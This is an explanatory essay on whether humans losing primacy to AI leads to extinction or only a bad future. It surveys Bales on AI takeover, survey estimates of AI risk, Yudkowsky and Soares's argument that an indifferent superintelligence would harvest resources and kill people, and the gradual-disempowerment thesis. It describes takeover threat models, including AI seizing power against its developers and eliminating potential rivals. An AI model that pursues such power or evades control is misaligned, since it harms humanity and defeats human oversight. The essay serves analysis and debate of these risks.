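# If humans stop being the main force in world events, does extinction or a bad future follow?

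## What it means for humans to stop being the main force

Human primacy means that humans are the main force shaping world events. People decide which forests stand, which animals breed and which wars begin. Nothing else on Earth has competed with them for that role in recorded history, but advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to people if humans lost their primacy. Some expect everyone to die, some expect people to gradually lose their income and influence, and some think people could live comfortably in a world they no longer run.

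The wording comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his 2021 Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he wrote that this century may bring about a world where "humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events". He described two ways this could happen. The first involves digital people, which are humanlike minds that run on computers and can therefore copy themselves and think faster. The earliest of them could multiply and work too fast for ordinary humans to follow, and the virtual conditions in which they started might shape everything afterwards. In the second, AI systems expand across the galaxy in pursuit of their own objectives and humans become fairly irrelevant. Karnofsky thought this second future could permanently prevent the main force in world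 events from being anything like a human.

He also estimated that if this century produces what he calls PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, there is at least a 50% chance that this is the century of the transition. On the same condition, he put at least a 25% chance on this century locking in the values of very stable civilisations that then fill the galaxy for billions of years. In his summary of the argument, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he judged PASTA more likely than not to arrive this century. Multiplying these probabilities gives minimums of a bit over one in four for the transition and one in eight for the lock-in. Karnofsky said he didn't mean the figures to be precise, and they are best read as one well-informed person's hunch from 2021.

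Neither figure is a probability of disaster. Karnofsky's transition includes both the end of civilisation and a change so large that present-day humans become a very small part of the population. A world of digital people without disease or poverty would count towards his 50%, and so would a massacre.

### Dying out and faring badly

People in this debate often make two claims together. The extinction claim is that humans will die out once they stop being the main force in world events, and the bad-outcome claim is that losing this position makes the future bad. The extinction claim is a prediction about whether humans survive. The bad-outcome claim depends on both a prediction and a view about what makes a future good, so people who agree on every fact could still disagree about it.

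Everyone could survive the end of humans as the main force in world events and still be left in a world where hardly anyone would want to live. Suppose, for example, that AI systems find human labour useful, want as much of it as they can get, and put down even minor interference. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes this possibility seriously for systems with sufficiently unbounded ambitions.

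Bales also describes a much gentler future, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and uses them to run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People have no say in most of what happens, but their own lives go well.

Humans could also die out while something valuable survives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite research on civilisation's long-run trajectories that allows for human descendants or other successors, and they treat the disappearance of the species and the destruction of its potential as separate claims. If the last biological humans died peacefully of old age and left behind a large, happy society of digital people, humans would be extinct, but it would be at least debatable whether the outcome was bad.

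So evidence that humans would survive isn't evidence that their future would be good, and evidence that their future would be bad isn't evidence that they would go extinct. A good argument that AI would leave people alive doesn't show that their lives would be worth living. Losing control of the future could also be a tragedy without killing anyone.

### Names for the possible endings

*Extinction* means the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a catastrophe that kills billions falls short of this if some people survive, and that humans live in scattered places and vary widely in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Someone who argues that extinction would follow therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors, as well as what would destroy the cities.

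*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term: the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom included both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the drastic, permanent curtailment of its potential, and in 2014 he wrote of its potential "for future desirable development". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) also treats extinction as one of several kinds of existential catastrophe. "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than "humans", so on Bostrom's definition human extinction with worthy successors might not be an existential catastrophe. "Desirable" adds a value judgement, because nobody can tell whether a surviving, well-fed humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe without deciding what it could and should have become. The term belongs with the bad-outcome claim, although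 many readers associate "existential" with the extinction claim.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power, against the intentions of their developers. Bales emphasizes that the AI systems must seize it. If a group of humans used AI to grab power for themselves, most people would lose power, but no AI would have taken over. There would also be no takeover if AI made the world so complex that humans could no longer understand or steer it, which is close to what writers on gradual disempowerment have in mind. Humans can therefore stop being the main force with or without a takeover, and a takeover leaves open what the AI systems would then do with people.

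*Disempowerment* is the loss of human power, and it can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks, much as a founder's stake in a growing company can gain value while the founder's vote counts for less. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure their basic needs. The future in which people keep the Earth and AI gets the galaxy is the most extreme and most comfortable form of relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment ends in extinction if it is total and lasts. Much of the disagreement about a world after human primacy is about whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment.

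Sienicki and Sienicki sort the worst cases by what people lose for good. Their three endpoints are human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse (people survive but can never rebuild the capacity for a viable civilisation) and permanent disempowerment (people may be numerous and prosperous but never regain meaningful influence over civilisation's direction). The endpoints can overlap, but in general none implies the others, except that extinction also ends human civilisation and influence.

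This has consequences for how one adds up risk. Write *E* for the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and *C* for an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*),

where *Q* is the probability of escaping all three endpoints given that the catastrophe has happened. The last term contains the slow cases, in which people hand over one decision after another, each for sensible reasons, until no realistic way back remains. Anyone who estimates existential risk by counting disasters alone has set that term to zero, perhaps without noticing. Nor can one get *Q* by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because whatever causes one may well cause another.

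Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula, so it organizes the question without answering it. They classify biological extinction as existential because they assume that humanity's prospects end with the species. They acknowledge this assumption and accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to change the classification.

### Three ways of losing power

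Most of the literature on AI takeover is about whether AI systems could seize vast power. Bales assumes they have seized it and finds that the consequences for people are less automatic than they seem.

He starts from two senses of "power". I have *power over* you if I can get you to do things you otherwise wouldn't. I have *power to* if I can do a wide range of things. He uses these senses to define three forms of human disempowerment.

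*Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions, with the players' consent and for their good, has legitimate power over the team and so does not dominate it. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a decent life, with food and shelter, social ties and some meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity as a whole losing its influence on the decisions that shape civilisation. A single human dictator who directed everything might be dreadful, but would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be making those decisions.

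The forms can occur separately. In the future where people keep the Earth, humanity is almost completely disenfranchised, but nobody has to be incapacitated. Absolute disempowerment corresponds to severe incapacitation. Loss of primacy itself is closest to disenfranchisement, so Bales's account of how disenfranchisement relates to extinction bears directly on the extinction claim. Extinction typically brings disenfranchisement, since people who don't exist typically influence nothing. Bales claims much less about whether disenfranchisement leads to extinction. Many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues, and if indifferent AI systems make those decisions instead, a safeguard disappears. That raises the risk of extinction but isn't enough to make it the expected result.

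AI can gain power without people losing it. Bales shows that assuming every gain for AI is a loss for people confuses domination, which requires a loser, with power to do things, which doesn't. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gets rich while the patients gain years of life. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with nearly any goal. That reason concerns power to do things, so it doesn't directly imply that people will lose anything.

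The better arguments each need extra premises. AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. This would require systems strong enough to overpower people, but weak enough that human work could still benefit them or human resistance could still threaten them. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Force would also have to offer the AI better prospects than trade. Bales thinks it might not, because people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled and could perhaps ally with some AI systems against others.

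The other argument does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. AI systems that gather resources for their own projects could leave people with too little, even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to them. Whether this happens depends almost entirely on the scope of the systems' goals. A stock-trading system whose goal is to advise, within the next minute, on one particular trade has little use for the world's resources. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has a reason to keep acquiring resources indefinitely, and the direction of civilisation as a whole matters to its goal. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have unlimited goals.

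Bales concludes that AI power could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems that are far more capable than humans, have goals of enormous scope and pursue power without bound. He considers the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most worried about takeover, are right to assume all this. But he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

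I think readers on either side can take something from this. Bales's caution is more persuasive because he grants from the start that AI will acquire substantial power and won't care about human flourishing. But he mostly sets aside worlds with many AI systems. He concedes in his notes that numerous modest systems, none of them ambitious, could together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field, so radical disempowerment might not require any single system of extreme power or ambition.

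### One number for two claims

The most widely quoted figures on AI risk come from a survey question that combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Katja Grace has led the survey four times since 2016, according to the organisation's methods *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

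AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The question keeps its joint wording in the Hungarian translation given by Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the median has doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance. Answers varied widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

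Even a perfect sample wouldn't show how likely these researchers think extinction is, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment. An answer of 10% means only that the respondent puts the chance of extinction at 10% or less. A researcher who puts 9% on disempowerment and 1% on extinction gives the same answer as one who puts 1% on disempowerment and 9% on extinction, assuming that neither double-counts. The word "similarly" also leaves respondents to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as everybody dying. One researcher might leave out a future in which people keep a pleasant Earth and AI gets the galaxy, while another, who considers the loss of self-government a catastrophe, might count it. Portfolio warns readers that the percentages are not odds of extinction.

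Other studies have since used versions of the survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from a Harvard audience before the event, though the audience was self-selected and the question differed in some details. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put the survey question to 241 language models. "Existential risk" is a fair label under Bostrom's definition, but someone who reads only the title could easily mistake the 10% for a chance of extinction.

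Everyday talk is even less precise. People in the AI industry give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who quote 5% and 50% may disagree about the future or may be forecasting different events.

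Philosophical arguments can define disempowerment broadly enough to include extinction. If "permanent disempowerment" means any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, it covers both extinction and a position like that of chimpanzees today, who survive on terms that humans set. The definition is coherent, but someone who proves permanent disempowerment in this sense still needs a further argument to show which of these outcomes would follow.

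## The view that AI indifferent to people would end humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that AI indifferent to people would cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), they did more than almost anyone to turn AI safety into a research field, then came to believe their research would be too little, too late, and turned to warning the public. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a New York Times bestseller.

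Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, though it leaves some conditions unstated. An otherwise approving *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong includes them, stating that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence (AI smarter and more capable than humans) under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques.

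Soares had already explained how an AI in control would lead to a dead humanity in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The post is about an AI that is truly indifferent to people. With its assumptions made explicit, the argument runs:

1. AI holds effectively all power.
2. More matter and energy would serve its goals better.
3. People and their habitat contain matter and energy that it could use, or stand in the way of using the rest.
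4. Nothing in its goals favours keeping people alive.
5. So it takes the resources, and people die.

This argument doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

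### Power and the appetite for resources

The post takes AI's total power for granted. Some commenters objected that Soares writes of "the AI" as if a single system would rule the world, when several competing ones seem more likely. Another commenter answered that a group of AI systems could divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. If so, the argument can work without a single ruler, as long as every system with real power is indifferent to people or at least goes along with the others.

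The view also depends on AI being able to manage without people. Today's systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, so an AI that killed everyone before it could do this work itself would cut off its own supplies. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* says complete extinction would require self-sufficient AI, able to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into new chips. The speaker expects AI to reach that point fairly late.

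The book includes a story of how a takeover might unfold. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story isn't a prediction, because any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few turns, even if each one is plausible. They think the outcome is easier to predict, since many paths lead to it. This reasoning is reasonable for forecasting a chess game against a much stronger player, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts that most paths lead to the outcome they predict.

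The premise about resources rests on the idea that they help with nearly any goal, which the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) credits to the researcher Stephen Omohundro. As Bales's stock-trading example showed, this gives an AI reason to want endless resources only if its goal is unlimited.

### How people would die

Soares starts from the fact that living things store energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is not much, but an AI could use it to think faster or launch probes sooner. Probes that leave earlier can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of range.

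Soares argues that an AI could have reason to harvest the biosphere for energy even though the sun and the asteroids hold much more, because it can harvest both. If the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract, an AI that gives life no weight has no reason to leave that energy where it is.

Sparing the biosphere wouldn't save people if the AI later blocked sunlight from reaching Earth. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of the star's energy. If an AI built one around the sun and left no gap for light to reach Earth, the planet would freeze.

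Commenting on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano finds a more ordinary route more important and easier to believe: AI systems industrialise as fast as they can, and the by-products wreck the climate. Speed would matter most to AI systems at war with one another, because a lead of a couple of days could win one of them a much larger share of all resources.

Waste heat is another possible danger, though Soares's post doesn't discuss it. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet sheds heat by radiating it into space. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The power that a warm body radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if *h* is the ratio of industrial heat to absorbed sunlight, the planet's absolute temperature rises by a factor of about (1 + *h*)^(1/4). Before any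 feedback from ice or clouds, that means around 6 or 7 °C of warming at *h* = 0.1 and around 50 °C at *h* = 1. Reaching *h* = 0.1 would take a 600-fold increase in energy use, or a little over nine doublings. Human economies would need centuries for that at recent growth rates, but factories that build more factories might need far less time.

The two climate routes require much less of the AI than building a Dyson sphere does, since speed and carelessness would be enough. All of these routes also help explain what would kill the last scattered survivors, a problem that Sienicki and Sienicki raised for extinction claims. A frozen planet would kill even people on a remote island who might have escaped a war or a plague.

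Soares adds that the AI would have a reason to kill people even if it had no use for their bodies or habitats. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor. He thinks killing people would be easier than securing every piece of infrastructure against whatever they might build next, or monitoring clever opponents who were trying to evade it.

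This motive depends heavily on how strong the AI is. One commenter pointed out that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent police to each human, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what people's own bodies use. Christiano finds it especially plausible that a weak AI would kill people to win a conflict. But weak AI may still depend on human workers, so the rival-AI motive applies best to systems that can already live without people but can't yet contain them easily. This range is narrower than Soares's presentation suggests and resembles the Goldilocks zone that Bales described.

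### Why the authors expect no care for people

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are unlikely to survive by being useful to AI or because it cares about them. They give two main reasons: for nearly every task, an AI could find something that works better than a human, and it probably wouldn't have even a slight concern for people.

Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit on which final goals it could have. This conflicts with some readers' expectation that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that it should be kind. If the thesis is right, an AI could understand human ethics thoroughly and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

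The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers, and that the thesis doesn't cover which of them researchers would want to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship and alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. This criticism is fair when someone offers orthogonality alone as a reason to expect indifference to people.

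Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers train modern AI systems by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the behaviour looks right, without knowing what goals the process has produced. In their book, they compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet their descendants invented contraception. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* they conclude that an AI's good behaviour today is fairly weak evidence of what it would do once it was much smarter and could reshape the world. The comparison gives a reason to worry, but it doesn't settle how likely failure is, because developers, unlike evolution, can to some extent inspect their results and change their methods.

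*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* points to chess, where a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need people for their different perspectives either, because it could design AI minds far more diverse than humans and cheaper to run. Soares also says that once an AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, trading with the person is no longer its best option. He gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell after the car arrived and which survive today largely because some people like them.

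### Replicas in place of people

An AI might value something that humans have or produce, such as beauty or truth. Elon Musk's xAI has proposed to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that such an AI would want people around. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares examine this kind of hope using a more neutral value, symmetry.

Suppose a superintelligence loves symmetry. It would have little reason to keep people, even though they are roughly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, because it could rearrange the atoms of their bodies into something more symmetrical and build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than civilisation does. Even if its idea of symmetry happened to rank the human form very highly, the people alive today wouldn't be the best specimens. It could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer improved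 ones, and store them using as few resources as possible, much as farmers who wanted eggs ended up keeping hens in cages. For people to live freely and well, the AI would have to care about their welfare directly.

The same reasoning is meant to apply to an AI that pursues truth or beauty. A population of free, happy humans would be very unlikely to maximise whatever exact measure of truth the AI used.

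I find this argument persuasive against the hope that some other attractive value would protect people as a by-product. It is weaker against attachment to particular individuals. A mother who loves her son wouldn't exchange him for an improved copy, because she isn't using him to get more of some quality. One commenter on Soares's post thought AI trained on human culture might similarly come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. Such an AI wouldn't be indifferent in the sense the argument requires, even without any special fondness for humanity.

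### Caring a little, in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares call it an illusion to hope that human welfare might be among an AI's many preferences. The hope is that even a slight preference for it would be enough, since a billionth of the universe would be a lavish home for humanity.

A little notation makes their reason clearer. Let *A* be how well the world satisfies an AI's strange main goals, and *H* how well free people are doing. An AI that maximises

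*U* = (1 − ε)*A* + ε*H*

cares about people by a tiny amount ε. If extra resources add less and less to *A*, the AI will eventually do better by spending some on *H*, and people get their share. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce something else, a term *H*′ that resembles *H* in familiar situations and differs from it elsewhere. A superintelligence would then find the world that scores best on *H*′, and that world might contain nothing anyone would recognise as human flourishing. Making *H*′ count for more wouldn't repair the difference.

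Human values are complex, so *H*′ could go wrong in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect this failure, since anyone able to get that close could probably get the rest right. A less accurate version of "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all life forms count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. An AI's other preferences could also interfere. Just as someone who loves nature might still remove its parasites, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them first.

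Yudkowsky and Soares present these examples as illustrations rather than predictions, and not all of them support the book's title. Humanity dies in some, but in others people live on in a stagnant or cruel world, under rules they didn't choose. They write that very few kinds of slight caring lead to a "wonderful future", but people could still be alive in a future that is far from wonderful. The examples are therefore better evidence that the outcome would be bad than that humanity would go extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that even a few happy humans in a terrarium would be a narrow and unlikely result, but that judgement rests on how strange they expect AI to be.

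### What the argument leaves to show

It is hard to dispute that people would die if AI had total power, endless use for resources and no reason of any kind to spare them. Soares claims no more than this for his post. In the comments he acknowledges, with some exasperation, that the argument doesn't show that everyone will probably die, because that conclusion also requires AI not to care about people at all. He refers readers elsewhere for the case that it won't care, and says only that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, once it is extremely capable and has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

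Having "no reason of any kind" to keep people alive is a stronger condition than not caring about them for their own sake. Another commenter noted that an AI that didn't care about people in this way might still keep them for science or trade, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. Soares finds such reasons relatively implausible, though he doesn't rule out exotic outcomes such as an AI selling stored human brain states to aliens. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover nearer 50% than 99%, largely because he thinks keeping people alive would take so few resources.

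The two also differ in what they count as killing everyone. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. If it therefore built an optimised facsimile of humanity, he would still say that it had killed everyone. That fits the definition of extinction used here if the original people die, but it means that Soares counts as death some futures that others would see as partial survival.

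### Reviewers who accept the danger but not the certainty

Several reviewers share the authors' alarm but doubt that their confidence is justified. The LessWrong reviewer would add "probably" before "dies". Jakub Kraus, writing for Lawfare in December 2025, calls the central thesis unproven because the book doesn't conclusively settle three questions that the thesis depends on: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that some examples don't quite make sense and that the book never fully explains some of its premises.

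The philosopher Will MacAskill also published a critical mini-review, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion that followed, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1% and 40%. He put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the exact meaning. He favours many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI progress at the critical time. He worries that presenting doom as near-certain, and a global halt as the only remedy, could discourage people from pursuing easier gains. His figures cover takeover and existential risk, not only extinction, so his probability of literal extinction could be lower.

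Bensinger objected that critics often say MIRI considers present-day safety work irrelevant to superintelligence, when MIRI actually considers it insufficient. He also argued that it's hard to be more than 90% confident that everything needed for a safe race to superintelligence will go right, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He asked how anyone who claims that current work is insufficient can be so sure, given that researchers may have help from fairly advanced AI and extra time gained by controlling it. Another commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will suffice.

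Each side can ask the other for proof, and doubt about both answers supports seeing extinction as a large risk rather than as almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Suppose that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have. The chance of extinction is then about 59%. To get near 100%, an advocate needs to show that almost every step is close to certain, or that the steps are really one, as they might be if a sufficiently capable AI could overcome any obstacle that people put in its way.

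Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, thinks the complaint about overconfidence misses the book's point. In his reply to a different critical review, he says the thesis is that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should give this a probability above 90%. Those are different claims, but readers still have to decide how much to believe the first. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who took part in the MacAskill discussion, thinks the book centres on the assertion that building superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and fails to justify it. Bensinger says that agreement on slowing down and on government involvement matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or higher.

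MacAskill's relative optimism is based partly on how fast he expects AI to improve. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a single year will bring as much progress as three to five years would at current rates. That would leave some time to study stronger systems before they could overpower everyone. He puts a 10–20% probability on a much larger jump, which would leave far less time, and says he could still change his mind.

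## The view that people lose out even if no AI seizes power

Soares's argument begins with AI already holding all the power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if no AI system ever tries to seize it, in a paper of which the machine-learning conference ICML published a version as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In the future they describe, AI systems may do what their designers intend and nobody plots against humanity, yet people still lose their say in events and perhaps their means of living. "Gradual" here means slower than a sudden takeover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, cites a summary that gives an estimate of perhaps five to ten years.

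### Why institutions serve people now

The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape everyone's future, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also can't run without human labour and thought.
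3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they may be unable to feed or protect themselves.

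The second claim matters most. Being needed protects people, but the extent of that protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large economy or state that could do without them. Mowshowitz points out that even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to work and fight. He also thinks "broadly" is generous to present-day institutions, which in his view can perform poorly because there is so much surplus to waste.

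80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how people could give up this protection through steps that each look like a success. In its example, a financial firm with AI traders beats its rivals, so the rivals buy AI traders too. Later, a company board overrules its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Signs of trouble appear only after that, as the systems pursue measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. Mowshowitz thinks the argument also needs a seventh claim, unstated in the paper, that competition will force people to let AI act without supervision, since anyone who insists on approving each decision will lose to someone who doesn't.

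### A state that can do without its citizens

The argument is clearest in the case of the state. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing people's work collects less if its citizens are ill, uneducated or in revolt, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to pay for schools and clinics. If most revenue comes from AI profits instead, that reason disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but doubts that tax is crucial to it, alluding to the many Americans who pay no income tax and can still vote.

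Rulers' reliance on people to use force may matter more. A ruler who wants to break up a protest needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on their neighbours. Automated security forces would remove that risk, and with it the threat of revolution. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, argued to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies.

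Politicians could rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. People would still be legally sovereign, but AI systems would do much of the work of applying the law, and officials might start to see human decisions as slow or a security risk.

Elections could continue through all of this. But votes matter partly because a government that ignores them may face strikes, unpaid taxes or mutiny. Without those threats, voters depend on the goodwill of the people in office. Duvenaud expects candidates to keep promising human oversight and then to find that they can't deliver it because of competition with other states.

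A government that no longer needs its citizens might stop looking after them but otherwise leave them in peace. Duvenaud gives a reason it might turn against them instead. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no work, plenty of free time and AI to help them organise, they could protest effectively enough to bring down a state that allowed it. Governments would therefore restrict protest, and they could also restrict movement, because they would no longer need people to travel to work.

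### How trouble spreads

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people may not be able to use one system to fix another, for example by having the state protect their jobs. Companies that replace their workers with AI make more money, which they can spend on influencing laws and public opinion. Weaker laws then let them replace more workers and make still more money. If the government also relies on those companies for its revenue, it has little reason to stand up to them. The same companies may also run the media that voters rely on for news.

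The same problem applies to culture. In the past, beliefs that stopped people from working or staying alive tended to disappear along with the groups that held them. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are very bad for people and still be rich and strong. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch, and pass ideas to one another without human involvement.

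Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture might end up like Indigenous cultures that flourish today but are marginal in the wider world. People could go on singing, worshipping and telling stories in communities they value, while having almost no effect on the civilisation around them. This would be relative disempowerment, which gives no reason to expect the communities to die out.

The most detailed critique of the paper, an Alignment Forum post called *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that culture would lose an important safeguard. But it argues that people with money would still decide which culture sells, even if AI made all of it. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were thriving. This reply is reasonable as long as people keep their money, so the cultural argument depends heavily on the economic one.

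### From losing influence to losing the means of life

Everything described so far could happen while people were comfortable and getting richer. Humanity would die out only if relative disempowerment became absolute, leaving people unable to meet their basic needs. In a brief argument, Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of power could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar, because it would be global and permanent and human flourishing requires substantial resources in global terms.

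Global disempowerment would leave people no refuge. If it were also permanent, they would be unable to respond to dangers that might arrive much later. Permanence is hard to establish, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment.

Humanity needs a lot of farmland, fresh water and energy, and a climate it can live in, but these needs don't by themselves put anyone in danger. A tenant with a large flat is safe until somebody else wants it and is able to evict them. The argument about resources therefore also has to assume that someone more powerful will compete with people for the same resources, and that neither law nor sympathy will stop them.

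Relative disempowerment means that people's share of the economy's total income falls. Absolute disempowerment means that their income drops below the cost of what they need to live. The first can continue forever without the second, because people's share can shrink towards zero while their income still grows faster than their living costs. For that competition to leave people hungry, living costs have to grow faster than people's income, for instance because AI-run industry keeps bidding up the price of land and energy. If people started with an income 100 times their living costs, and those costs grew three percentage points a year faster than their income, they would reach the edge of subsistence after a little over 150 years.

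Duvenaud told Wiblin that life might be good for a long time, with people enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening phase would come later, when the economy had doubled so often that land, power or some other basic resource became scarce again. He imagines a family living happily on an acre that could support millions of virtual beings, which the rest of society might come to see as "criminally decadent".

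Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small income forever, and called that outcome plausible. The case for extinction depends on people losing even that income, a step he considers among the paper's fuzzier parts.

Some accounts leave the step out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart, based on its economic scenario, that goes from people losing their jobs to people being unable to afford to survive. That follows only if they have no other income. The paper also recommends making sure that people's needs are met after AI has spread, which would prevent job loss from having that result.

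People can also survive on far less than they need to flourish, and a small population needs less than a large one. So the reason Kulveit and colleagues give is stronger support for a bad future than for extinction.

### AI that serves its owners

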